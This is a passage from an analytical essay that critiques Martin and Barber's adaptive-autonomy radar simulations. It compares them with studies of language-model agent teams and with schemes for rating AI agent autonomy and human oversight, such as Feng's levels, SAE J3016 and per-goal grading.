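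In the main experiments, three ships sit at equal distances around a central point. A fourth ship at the centre, such as a fishing boat, has a radar half as strong as the others, and no agent controls its frequency. The three agents have identical abilities, and no humans take part. Martin and Barber wanted to show that better performance alone can justify changing who decides, even without differences in skill, safety or trust.

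Four features define a situation:

- **Communication** works between all the ships or between none of them.
- **Position sensing** is perfect or absent. Ships without it register the others as very far away.
- **Interference** is mutual, or it affects only ships level with the source or further north. In the northward case, a southern ship can disturb a northern one without suffering anything itself.
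- **Distance from the centre** takes one of nine values from 0 to 58 km. At 0 km all the ships are in the same spot, while at 58 km no choice of frequencies causes any interference.

This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 9 = 72 situations.

### How ships decide under each grade

The agents work in repeated processing phases. In each phase, an agent can try once to find better frequencies. The agents then act, the simulator updates the environment, and the sensors take new readings.

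A locally autonomous ship chooses only its own frequency and switches in the same phase, so a decision takes one phase. It tries to reduce interference for the whole group. In one phase out of four it keeps its frequency even if it has interference, because switching carries a higher penalty than staying. If a new frequency would raise total interference by no more than 15%, the ship adopts it half the time. This helps the group get out of a mediocre arrangement that no single ship can improve by switching.

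A master looks for better frequencies for all the ships it controls if any of them has interference. It adopts a plan only if the plan lowers the total interference. It then changes its own frequency and orders the command-driven ships to change theirs, which they do in the next phase, so a decision takes two phases.

In a consensus, a decision takes at least three phases:

1. Each ship works out a plan for the whole group, as a master would, and sends it to the others along with details of its own ship, including its position.
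2. Each ship updates its model of the others and votes for the plan that it expects to cause the least interference. It can also vote to leave the frequencies alone.
3. The ships count the votes and carry out the winning plan, with a fixed rule for ties.

Each arrangement has a weakness. When two locally autonomous ships interfere with each other, each looks for a new frequency in three phases out of four. Both therefore look at once in 9 phases out of 16, and they may jump to the same frequency. A master avoids this, but its plan is only as good as its model of where the ships are. Consensus pools what the ships know and offers several plans to choose from, but it is the slowest and needs the most communication.

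### Five frameworks in 72 situations

Martin and Barber compared the five global frameworks they had chosen for three agents: All LA, All CN, All M/CD and two mixtures, in which one ship works alone while the other two form an M/CD pair or a consensus. They tested each framework in 72 situations and ran each of the 360 resulting cases 200 times, with different starting frequencies and random choices, for 72,000 runs in total. For each run, they recorded the average interference per unit of time.

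Starting frequencies strongly affect the results, since some starts have almost no interference to remove. Barber and Martin therefore compared each framework with the average of all five from the same start. If the five scored 40, 50, 50, 50 and 60, the average would be 50, so the best framework would get −0.2 and the worst +0.2. They then averaged these relative scores over the 200 runs.

They also report results for groups of four to eight ships. This table gives the share of situations in which each global framework performed best in the smallest and largest groups.

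| Global framework | Three agents | Eight agents |
|---|---|---|
| All locally autonomous | 44% | 31% |
| All in one consensus | 13% | 21% |
| One master over all the others | 4% | 6% |
| Master group plus locally autonomous agents | 13% | 3% |
| Smaller consensus plus other agents | 0% | 4% |
| No clear winner | 26% | 36% |

Agents left out of the smaller consensus are locally autonomous in the group of three and form a master group in the larger groups. The figures for eight agents add up to 101% because of rounding.

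No framework was best in every situation, as Martin and Barber had predicted. Most of the differences were statistically significant. The share of situations in which full consensus performed best rose from 13% with three agents to 21% with six, and stayed there. The share for local autonomy fluctuated without a trend.

The table shows how often each framework won, but not by how much. With 200 runs per case, even a very small advantage can be statistically significant.

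Much of the variation depends on whether the radios work. Martin and Barber mention that All LA tends to perform best without communication and All CN with it. This follows almost directly from the procedures, since ships waiting for votes or orders that can't arrive stay on their starting frequency. Communication is down in half of the 72 situations, and in those, four of the five frameworks include at least one ship that can't respond to interference.

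The percentages fit this explanation closely. For three agents, 44% of 72 situations is about 32. There are 36 situations without communication, and in four of these the ships are 58 km from the centre, where no framework can do better than another, which leaves 32. All LA may therefore have won every situation without communication where the frameworks could differ, and none of the others. The match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the 44% reflects how often the radios failed more than the merits of deciding alone.

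Even so, the other winning frameworks are evidence for the prediction. Full consensus won 9 situations, a master pair with one ship alone won 9, and a single master won 3. All three need communication, so the best framework seems to vary even among situations where the radios work, which is more interesting than the finding that ships waiting for messages do badly when none arrive.

### Switching against staying put

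For the second experiment, Martin and Barber generated 20 scenarios, each a sequence of 27 situations lasting 150 time units. At each change of situation, coin tosses decided whether communication worked, whether ships could sense positions and whether interference was mutual. The ships moved outwards one step at a time to 58 km and then back. In a scenario that begins at the centre, they visit each of the nine distances three times. The simulator also gave every radar a new random frequency at each change, so the group couldn't settle on one solution.

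They compared seven policies in each scenario. Five policies each kept one of the global frameworks from the first experiment throughout. A sixth switched frameworks at random, to test whether change by itself was enough to help. This policy couldn't work in practice, because all the ships have to choose the same framework at the same moment, which the experimenters arranged by giving every ship the same random seed. The seventh was the adaptive policy, in which the agents chose frameworks by expected benefit and cost, using the results recorded in the first experiment.

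In all 20 scenarios, the adaptive ships had less interference than ships using any of the six other policies. If the adaptive policy and one of the others were equally good, the chance of the adaptive policy doing better in all 20 would be about one in a million. Martin and Barber found similar results for groups of four to eight agents.

### Why the adaptive ships were likely to win

Luck doesn't explain the result, but the design explains a good deal of it. The agents had recorded results for all 72 situations, from the same simulator that then tested them. An invented example shows how much this helps:

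| Policy | Interference with communication | Interference without it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always locally autonomous | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Always consensus | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Better of the two each time | 20 | 30 | 25 |

Choosing the best entry in every situation can't give a worse average than sticking to one row, unless switching costs more than it gains.

Switching frameworks had little downside in Martin and Barber's simulator. Each situation lasted so much longer than the negotiation over a new framework that they treated the delay as negligible. The frequencies were also randomly reset whenever the situation changed, so every ship had to start searching again whether or not it switched frameworks. The adaptive ships switched at these moments, when they had no good solution to lose. At sea, a group that switched frameworks might have to abandon a half-finished solution while a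 group that kept its framework carried on working.

The agents also needed to know which situation they were in. The recorded results depend on the distance between ships, but in half of the situations the ships can't sense each other's positions. They could work out the distance if they knew the formation and their own position in it, but Martin and Barber don't explain how the agents identified the situation. A real fleet would sometimes misidentify the situation and choose a framework suited to a different one.

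The simple set of rules did about as well as the recorded results, which partly addresses these worries. But if a few rules are enough, a designer could write them into the system from the start, for example "decide by consensus, and work alone if the radios fail". The experiment included no such policy for comparison. The fixed policies that relied on communication left ships waiting for messages in about half of the situations, which a designer who expected radio failures would be unlikely to allow.

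This fallback is itself a change of framework, and so a simple case of what the experiment was meant to justify. But it weakens the case for the rest of the machinery, because agents can stop using a broken radio without negotiating over five frameworks. The extra machinery is worthwhile only if choosing among frameworks improves results when communication works, and the comparison with the fixed policies doesn't separate that gain from the gain of not waiting for messages.

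### Other differences between the frameworks

Martin and Barber want to show that who decides affects performance, but several other things changed along with it.

When searching for a better arrangement, a locally autonomous ship sometimes accepts a slightly worse one, while a master accepts only improvements. If total interference is 100, a ship working alone may accept 110, but a master insists on less than 100. A master can therefore get stuck where ships working alone would escape. A central planner could also accept worse arrangements, so this restriction isn't inherent to being a master. Barber and Martin justify the difference by saying that the master's framework has more central control, but this doesn't show whether central control or the search rule produced the results.

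The ships also had different information under each framework. Members of a consensus send each other their positions along with their plans, but a command-driven ship only waits for orders. When ships can't sense one another, a master may be planning for ships it believes to be very far away, while members of a consensus know where everyone is. A master could also ask for position reports without changing the framework, so any advantage of consensus in these situations could come from the reports instead of the shared decision.

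Three agents deciding by consensus compare three plans before acting, while a master considers only its own plan. A master could also draft three plans and keep the best.

A cleaner test would run each framework with and without the gamble, and with and without position reports. That would quadruple the number of cases to 1,440, which seems manageable for a simulation.

The Austin group has itself used different procedures for the same grades of autonomy. In the 2000 demonstration by Barber and colleagues, a locally autonomous ship looked for a frequency that met all the spacing requirements it knew of. If it found none before a random time limit, it jumped to a random frequency. A master chose its own frequency first and then added the others one by one, starting again if they didn't all fit. The 2006 experiments used other procedures, so the ranking of the frameworks could differ between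 the two.

Martin and Barber warn readers not to treat the results as a guide to which framework suits which kind of situation in other systems. They point out that if a system had a poor negotiation method, every framework with several decision-makers would do badly in it, and no one could have predicted that from their results.

### One goal per ship

Each ship in these experiments had a single goal, managing the frequency of its radar, so no ship could be command-driven about one goal and a master about another. A single label per ship would have recorded its grade of autonomy just as well.

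The results therefore support changing how a group makes decisions, but the experiments don't test the benefit of grading each goal separately. That test would need ships with at least two goals, such as reducing interference and avoiding collisions. One group could grade the two goals differently, while a control group would have to use the same framework for both. Separate grades would help if, for example, each ship had to decide instantly how to avoid a collision but the choice of frequencies could wait for a vote.

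Such a test would also show how quickly the number of cases grows with each added goal. If the ships could use any of the five global frameworks for each of two goals, they would have 25 combinations to choose from. Recording results for all of them in 72 situations would take 1,800 cases instead of the 360 needed for one goal, and a third goal would raise that to 9,000. The goals may also affect each other, since a ship that moves to avoid a collision changes the interference. If they do, the agents couldn't record each goal's results separately and combine them.

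### When the result should carry over

The article's abstract claims only that no framework is best "for at least one multi-agent system". Martin and Barber give three conditions under which they think their conclusion would transfer to another system:

1. The agents' situation changes during normal operation.
2. It doesn't change faster than the agents can respond and solve a problem.
3. The best framework varies between situations by a useful margin.

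The second condition depends on the framework. Consensus needs at least three phases to reach a decision, so if the situation changed every two phases, ships using consensus would never reach one, while ships working alone could still respond. Agents in such conditions might do best to stay locally autonomous throughout, even if consensus would perform best in every situation that lasted long enough.

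Only the third condition takes work to check. The first experiment set out to establish something close to it for the radar simulator, and a designer has to establish it again for each new system. That could require many trial runs or good knowledge of similar systems. It would also help to require that the agents can recognise the situation and predict which framework suits it, a condition Martin and Barber don't list. Otherwise, the best framework may vary a great deal without the agents being able to benefit.

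### Communication delay in other problems

Research on distributed constraint optimisation gives some independent evidence that the best arrangement varies. In these problems, each agent sets one or more values, and the agents try to minimise the total penalty for conflicts between these values, much as the ships do with their frequencies. *Impact of Problem Centralization in Distributed Constraint Optimization Algorithms* (Davin and Modi, 2005) compares Adopt, which keeps the problem spread among the agents, with OptAPO, which partly centralises it.

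Earlier comparisons had counted cycles, the rounds of computing and exchanging messages, and OptAPO needed fewer than Adopt. But gathering a problem in one agent gives that agent more to compute in each cycle. Davin and Modi therefore measured running time, counting both the computation in each cycle and the delay between cycles. On this measure, Adopt was faster over a range of delays.

Delay can change which method does better. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a partly centralised method needs 10 cycles of 50 computing units each, and a distributed method needs 100 cycles of 1 unit each.

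| Delay per cycle | Partly centralised | Distributed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 10 × 51 = 510 | 100 × 2 = 200 |
| 10 units | 10 × 60 = 600 | 100 × 11 = 1,100 |

The distributed method performs better when messages are fast, and the partly centralised method performs better when they are slow. Martin and Barber cite this research as evidence that the better choice depends on communication delay. But the research concerns where the computing happens, not who has authority over whom. Agents could send all their data to one machine and still vote on whether to accept its answer.

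The radar experiments count decision time in phases. A lone ship plans one frequency in a phase, while a master plans frequencies for the whole group. If planning for eight ships takes longer than planning for one, counting phases makes the master look faster than it is.

### Groups of language-model agents

More recent evidence comes from agents that run on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks, or sets of tasks. One model was unavailable for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. Every configuration had the same prompts, tools and budget of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

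Three of their team types roughly match Barber and Martin's grades:

- In a **centralised** team, one agent divides the task among three others and combines their results, like a master with command-driven agents.
- In a **decentralised** team, three agents debate for three rounds and try to agree, like a consensus.
- In an **independent** team, three agents work separately and a final step joins their answers together, which is closest to local autonomy.

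The fourth type, a hybrid, adds some direct messages between the agents of a centralised team. The table shows how the three main types did compared with a single agent. The percentages are relative, so a team that solves 60% of tasks where a single agent solves 40% is listed as +50%.

| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
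| Business tasks with many tools | 63% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% | −42% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −3% | −5% |

On the sixth benchmark, which consists of command-line tasks, independent teams did 2% better than a single agent and centralised teams did 19% worse. Averaged over all benchmarks and team types, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents.

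The best arrangement varies with the task, even though all the agents can communicate. Kim and colleagues trace the largest differences to whether a task divides into independent parts. In financial analysis, one agent can read regulatory news while another studies company filings and a third looks at operations. In Minecraft, a single agent can craft a wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. Only the crafting job was necessary, because the look-up was instant and every agent could see the inventory, and the team used much of its budget on messages.

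Independent teams came last on all five benchmarks in the table, while local autonomy won most often in the radar simulator. This contrast reflects differences between the tests as much as between the agents. Half of the radar situations rule out communication, but none of the benchmarks do. Each ship could also solve part of the problem by itself, while the three language-model agents all worked on the same question. The step that joined their answers didn't compare them or take a vote. Kim and colleagues chose this to isolate the effect of working in parallel, but some of the losses could come from combining the answers poorly rather than from independence itself. Similarly, the search rules in the radar experiments could explain some of the results there.

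Kim and colleagues also tried to predict the best arrangement from features of the task and the model, as an adaptive agent must. Their formula picked the best of the five for 87% of the configurations they had held back, against 20% for random guessing. For three newer models on the web research benchmark, it predicted that the hybrid would be best, with a 56% success rate. The hybrid scored between 39% and 44%, and a centralised or decentralised team was best each time, with 48% to 50%. Selection from past results worked well on familiar cases but badly on cases just outside them. This is a reason for caution about the radar results, because the ships were tested only in situations already recorded.

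Their most prominent rule is that teams stop helping once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. It matched 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on software repair and command-line tasks. The statistical support for it is weaker than they suggest. When they allow for results from the same benchmark being related, the p-value of the term that represents the rule in their formula rises from 0.004 to 0.105, so the term is no longer significant. The term that remains significant is the single agent's score by itself, which shows mainly that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team. Decentralised teams also gained 6% on the business tasks, even though a single agent already solved 63% of them.

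They also tested which agent should be in charge, a question Martin and Barber excluded by making all their agents identical. In centralised teams on the web research tasks, they paired a strong model with a weak one from the same company. In all three pairs, teams did slightly better with the weak model in charge, by 21% to 19%, 42% to 37% and 23% to 18%. The differences are only two to five tasks in a hundred, but they suggest that which model does the work may matter more than which model assigns it, at least on tasks this hard.

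### Division of work, order and rejection

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) separates the effect of the task from the effect of the organisation more carefully. It describes teams of one to five identical agents working on tasks with 18 independent parts, ten parts in a chain and ten independent parts, or 16 parts that depend on each other. If every part takes equally long and messages take no time, five agents can finish the 18 independent parts in 4 steps instead of 18. The mixed task takes them at least 10 steps instead of 20, because the parts in the chain must be done one after another. Two agents can already finish it in 10 steps, so adding three more saves no time.

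The paper predicts that decentralised teams will send more messages and have more conflicts, such as two agents editing the same file. Centralised teams with fixed assignments should suffer more from "stragglers", slow agents that hold up everyone else. In the radar experiments, however, consensus would suffer most from a slow member, because each ship waits for every other ship's plan before it votes. The simulator had no slow ships, so the experiments did not show this weakness.

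The order in which agents act may matter as much as who directs them. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) reports over 25,000 runs with 8 models, 8 protocols and teams of 4 to 256 agents. The best protocol had agents act in a fixed order but let each choose its own role. It beat fully autonomous coordination by 44% and, in teams of 16, centralised coordination by 14%. The title attributes the result to self-organisation, but a designer still fixed the order. In Barber and Martin's terms, order belongs to the procedure that agents use within a framework, so two teams with the same (D, G, C) record could perform very differently.

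This result is also some evidence against the idea that the best arrangement always varies. If one protocol were best for most tasks, agents would gain little from switching. But the protocol with the best average can still do worse than another on some tasks, as in the radar experiments, where the policy with the lowest average interference was not the best on every task.

The (D, G, C) record also can't express the authority to reject work. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) compares flat teams with hierarchical teams, where authority means that one agent can reject another's output and force a revision. The paper starts from Kocak, Levinthal and Puranam's theory that members of a flat team come to agree on vague, averaged positions, while a team with a leader reaches a sharp position but may settle on a poor one so quickly that it stops searching. The radar master behaves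 similarly because it never accepts a worse plan, though its programmers wrote that behaviour in.

The theory assumes that people revise their beliefs in response to authority. Language-model agents may comply without doing so, and a team could then produce the answer its leader wants without any member having found a reason for it. A command-driven ship also obeys without being convinced, but its master has done the planning. A language-model worker is usually there to contribute its own judgement, which the leader loses if the worker only complies.

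Most of these comparisons give a whole team one arrangement for a whole task. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) comes closer to grading each goal separately. It divides a task into units and sends each one to a centralised or a decentralised branch, and the probability of choosing the decentralised branch is adjustable. The models, agents and branches stay the same while the probability changes, which avoids the radar experiments' confusion between search rules and authority. With a probability of one half, the team would decide about half of the units centrally and leave the rest to lower-level agents.

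The probability determines how many units take each branch, but a designer sets it in advance. An adaptive team in Martin and Barber's sense would choose the branch for each unit based on that unit and the current situation, and could change its choice partway through. Kim and colleagues' formula selects an arrangement based on the task, but only before the work starts. Their results are evidence about whether the best arrangement varies, but they don't show whether language-model agents would gain from changing it during a run.

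## One level for a whole AI system against one grade for each goal

Barber and Martin grade an agent's part in the decisions about one goal. Designers, assessors and regulators more often give an entire AI system a single level for how much it does without a person.

### From undersea vehicles to AI agents

Most such scales descend from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on people who operate undersea vehicles from a distance. Sheridan and Verplank thought that intelligent, fully autonomous undersea robots were not yet available. They recommended giving operators modest computer aids and leaving high-level planning and decisions to people. Their scale of automation has ten levels, which later researchers usually give in this form:

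1. The computer offers no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then acts.
7. It acts and then informs the person.
8. It acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

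In some ways this scale is finer than the Austin grades. The computer decides alone at levels 7 to 10, so all four would count as locally autonomous, though they differ in what the person finds out afterwards. Level 6 gives the person a veto, which (D, G, C) can't represent. But the scale covers only one person and one computer, so it can't describe two programs that decide together or a program that gives orders to another.

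Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without involving its user. They name five levels after the role left to the user:

1. Operator: the user plans the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. Collaborator: both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent plans and leads, but asks the user for expertise and preferences.
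4. Approver: the agent turns to the user only when it gets stuck or needs permission for a consequential action.
5. Observer: the user can read the agent's logs and switch it off, but can't otherwise intervene.

In their main example, a user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, tools and computer are the same at every level. At level 1 the user plans the research, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. At level 3 the agent drafts the plan and rewrites it after the user comments. At level 4 it asks the user only for things like passwords and approval of the report's format, and at level 5 it delivers a finished report.

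Feng and colleagues therefore treat the level as a design choice, separate from capability. A very capable agent is at a low level if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can use only a calculator is highly autonomous if it runs all day without supervision.

Other researchers have taken up these levels, but the vocabulary is not settled. The compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents them alongside an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, in which the AI is a "consultant" at level 2. In Feng's scale, the user is the consultant at level 3, so the word implies a fairly passive AI in Morris's scale and a fairly independent one in Feng's. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines its own five levels from four dimensions of authority and matches each level to a range on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

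Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, rate agents by reading their code, which is cheaper and safer than running them. Three raters scored ten applications of AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents from language models. They gave each application a lower, middle or higher score on five attributes:

- the actions it can take;
- the environment it runs in;
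- how freely its agents interact;
- how often it consults a person;
- how well people can see what it does.

Some scores follow directly from a setting. AutoGen lets a developer set an agent to ask for human input always, only at the end or never, and these options correspond to the three scores for human involvement.

Cihon and colleagues measured how well the raters agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score was 0.64 overall but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers add their own tools, which are hard to assess. Cihon and colleagues left out the agent's goals and its interactions with other agents, both of which the Austin grades describe, because they thought code inspection alone might not capture them.

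### Rating a function or a feature

Some schemes fall between a whole-system level and a grade for each goal. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a system's work into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which can have its own level of automation. A ship's system might collect and analyse radar readings automatically, suggest a new frequency, and leave the officer to make the switch.

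Separate levels for analysis and choice would show that a program does all the analysis while a person makes the choice. The Austin (D, G, C) record has no place for an agent that only supplies analysis, because it covers decisions and the duty to carry them out. But one set of four levels for the whole system wouldn't show that the person chooses frequencies and the program chooses repair times.

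SAE J3016, the standard for driving automation, comes closer to grading by goal because it assigns its levels, from 0 to 5, to driving features. At level 2 the system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, and at level 3 it drives but may ask the human to take over. At level 4 it handles its own failures within set conditions, and at level 5 it does so without limits on conditions. One car can have a level 2 feature for motorways and a level 4 feature for parking.

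The table compares the schemes on four questions.

| Scheme | What does it rate? | In relation to whom? | Who sets the rating? | Can it change during use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues | each of four functions | a human operator | the designer | yes, if the designer provides for it |
| SAE J3016 | each driving feature | a human driver | the manufacturer | each feature keeps its level, but the driver can turn it on or off |
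| Feng and colleagues | a whole agent | its user, human or AI | the developer, with a possible outside certifier | not above the certified maximum |
| Cihon and colleagues | five attributes of an application | mainly its human users and developers | outside raters | only if the code or its settings change |
| Barber and Martin | an agent's part in deciding about each goal | every other agent, human or not | the agents, within the designer's options | yes |

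### An office assistant with four goals

Suppose an AI agent works as one person's office assistant. It decides alone when meetings take place, but pays a bill only when the user orders it to. It writes reports with a second AI agent, and neither can finalize a draft alone. It also directs two helper agents that collect travel quotes.

| Goal | Who decides (D) | Who must carry it out (C) | Assistant's grade | Assistant's share of control | User's role in Feng's scheme |
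|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule meetings | assistant | assistant | locally autonomous | 1 | observer |
| Pay bills | user | assistant | command-driven | 0 | operator |
| Write reports | assistant and writing agent | assistant and writing agent | true consensus | 0.5 | observer |
| Collect travel quotes | assistant | two helpers | master | 1 | observer |

The last column applies the five roles goal by goal, although Feng and colleagues designed them for the agent as a whole. Even then, the roles leave out two relationships that the grades show. The assistant needs the writing agent's agreement on what to write in the reports. But the user plays no part in writing them and is therefore an observer, a role that suggests the assistant can write whatever it likes.

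The assistant's level leaves out its authority over its helpers for a different reason. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. The assistant is therefore the helpers' user, and each helper has a level in relation to it. The assistant's own level stays the same however many helpers it directs, even if it directs none.

### Reducing four grades to one level

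A single level for this assistant depends on how its shares of control are combined. The highest share is 1, and the average is 2.5 ÷ 4, or about 0.63. If payments are weighted at 70% for importance and the other three goals at 10% each, the weighted average is 0.25.

The table compares it with two other assistants. One decides alone about payments and takes orders about meetings, but is otherwise the same. The other has one of four equal votes on every goal, including payments.

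| Assistant | Highest | Average | Weighted by importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes orders about payments | 1 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Decides alone about payments | 1 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Has one of four votes on everything | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The highest share is a quick warning that the assistant decides something alone, but it doesn't show whether the assistant decides about meetings or money. The average doesn't separate the first two assistants either, although most employers would care a lot about the difference. The weighted figure does separate them, but it is the same for an assistant that can't spend anything without an order and one that helps decide every payment.

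The weights also need a justification. An employer might weight the goals by how the assistant spends its day, giving meetings 70% and the other goals 10% each. This would raise the first assistant's figure from 0.25 to 0.85 without any change in the assistant. None of the three methods reflects its authority over the helpers either, since a master and a locally autonomous agent both have a share of 1. If it dismissed the helpers and collected the quotes itself, every figure would stay the same.

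A further problem is that averaging treats positions on the spectrum as amounts. Having half the say over two goals may be quite different from having all the say over one and none over the other, though the average is the same.

### The case for one level

A single level is much easier to use because a buyer or regulator can understand it without a list of the agent's goals and can attach rules to it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own AI agents by risk, adopts Feng's five levels and ties higher ones to stricter controls. It also cites the SAE standard as evidence that such scales can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice. The standard does support that claim, but its levels apply to features, so it equally supports ratings narrower than a whole system.

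Feng and colleagues also propose certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level. The body would run its own private tests and, if the agent passed, issue a certificate that other developers and agents could read. A new tool or a different environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to apply again, with a quicker procedure for minor changes.

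A maximum level for the whole system covers goals that nobody foresaw. If the assistant starts booking hotels next month, a maximum of level 4 still applies, while a list of permitted grades for each goal might not mention hotels. Violations are also easier to prove, because an inspector needs only one case where the agent exceeded its level and doesn't have to settle which goal it was pursuing.

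It is hard to choose one ceiling for the whole assistant. If the assistant is to schedule meetings without asking, the ceiling must be level 5, which also lets it pay bills without asking. If the ceiling is level 1 because of payments, the user has to direct every meeting. Level 4 is a reasonable compromise, since the user can require approval for a list of actions that includes payments. But the list then mostly determines what the assistant can do without asking. Two assistants at level 4 can have completely different lists, so knowing that an assistant is certified at level 4 may be of little use to someone worried about payments.

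A developer could instead split the assistant in two, with a calendar agent at level 5 and a payment agent at level 1. Each certificate would then be informative. But an agent's user can be another AI, so the calendar agent could become the payment agent's operator. The payment agent would still act only on orders, as its certificate requires, but no human would decide about any payment. A certificate for payments would have to state who the user must be. A (D, G, C) record would show this substitution because it names the deciders.

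Certifiers also need a reliable test. Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent tries a set of tasks without help and the testers then increase the user's involvement until it succeeds often enough. The amount of help it needs determines its level. But certifiers need to know how much freedom an agent will take, which this test doesn't measure. An agent that needs frequent correction but never waits for it is more worrying than a competent one that asks first.

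### The case for grades by goal

Grading each goal separately lets people see what they disagree about. One manager calls the office assistant highly autonomous because it runs the calendar, and another calls it a mere tool because it can't spend money. They may agree on all four grades and differ only over which goal matters most. A single level combines the facts about control with that judgement, and an outsider can't separate the two.

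Two of the applications that Cihon and colleagues inspected, Dream Team, which develops software, and GraphRAG, which answers questions from data, each have one sub-agent that involves a person, while the sub-agents that do the work run without one. The raters put Dream Team in the highest band for human involvement, meaning the least involvement, and GraphRAG in the lowest, possibly because the person is a fallback in Dream Team and the main source of input in GraphRAG. In both cases, one score has to cover several agents that people supervise very differently. Separate grades would show which agents a person supervises.

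Grading each goal also helps trace mistakes. If a helper books the wrong hotel, a record with the assistant in D and the helper in C shows that the assistant had authority over the choice. A single rating for the whole system shows only how far the user was involved.

Grading each goal separately has drawbacks. Somebody has to list the goals, and splitting or merging them can change the grades. A long list is also harder to read and check than a single number. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, a practitioner's guide to coding agents, Osmani suggests a compromise, which is to keep levels but ask what level each task deserves and what verification would justify it. This handles the payments and the calendar separately, though a task's level still doesn't describe authority over helpers.

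### What the grades leave out

As with the thermostat, a grade doesn't show how capable the agent is. It also doesn't show how much harm the agent could do. An assistant that decides alone whether to delete a duplicate file has the same grade as one that decides alone whether to delete the company's records. The code inspection by Cihon and colleagues would reflect some of this difference, because it scores the actions an agent can take and whether the agent can alter the machine it runs on.

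Harm and autonomy often vary separately. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used its Claude model to score nearly a million actions by AI agents from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Automated checks on whether a system was running averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while requests to retrieve and display patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. The scores are a model's rough judgements, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether some of the actions were simulations, so only the contrast is worth relying on.

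Barber and Martin also deliberately leave out the importance of each goal. They reserve it for a later assessment of the agent's overall autonomy, but they give no method for weighing the goals. The office assistant's figures of 0.25 and 0.85 show how much the overall assessment depends on that weighing.

For somebody responsible for the agents, the most serious omission is any guarantee that an agent's grade will last. Agents that choose their own grades can change them, and any member of a framework can leave it without permission. If the record lists the assistant as command-driven about payments at noon, the overseer can't conclude that it will still be command-driven at one o'clock. A certificate that sets a maximum level is meant to provide this assurance.

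### How people supervise agents in practice

People supervise Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in very different ways. By default it asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it approve everything automatically. In recent Anthropic data, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, and the rate passed 40% by around 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This difference is difficult to place on a single scale because experienced users check less in advance but interrupt more. They may also take on harder tasks,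 which would lead to more interruptions however they supervise the agent.

Supervision also varies with the task. Anthropic estimated that a human was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks that customers gave their agents, but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. The drop is rather uncomfortable, since one might expect people to watch difficult work more closely. One reason for the drop is that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps.

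Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A single figure for the session would not show this difference, much as an average does not show the office assistant's payments.

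These percentages count how many decisions each side made, while the Austin share measures an agent's say in decisions that several agents make together. A user who makes seven of ten planning decisions alone is in a different position from one who holds 70% of the vote on all ten. The count also gives equal weight to choosing a programming language and choosing what the program is for.

The agent did more by itself for users who knew more about the task. It typically took about five actions after a prompt from a novice and about twelve after one from an expert. This gap appeared within every kind of work. Anthropic rated expertise separately for each task, so a senior engineer could be a novice in an unfamiliar programming language. A single level fixed before release can't describe this variation, but it can still limit it.

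The data come from one company, mostly from software work, and that company's own model made the classifications. They show that supervision varies with the task and the person, but they don't test whether giving each goal its own grade would make agents safer or more useful.

### A permitted range for each goal

An overseer could combine the two approaches by setting a permitted range for each goal and letting the agents choose within it. For the office assistant, the ranges might be:

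| Goal | Permitted arrangements |
|---|---|
| Pay bills | only the user decides |
| Schedule meetings | the assistant or the user decides, or both together |
| Write reports | the assistant and the writing agent decide together, with or without the user |
| Collect travel quotes | the assistant or the user decides, and only the two named helpers take orders |

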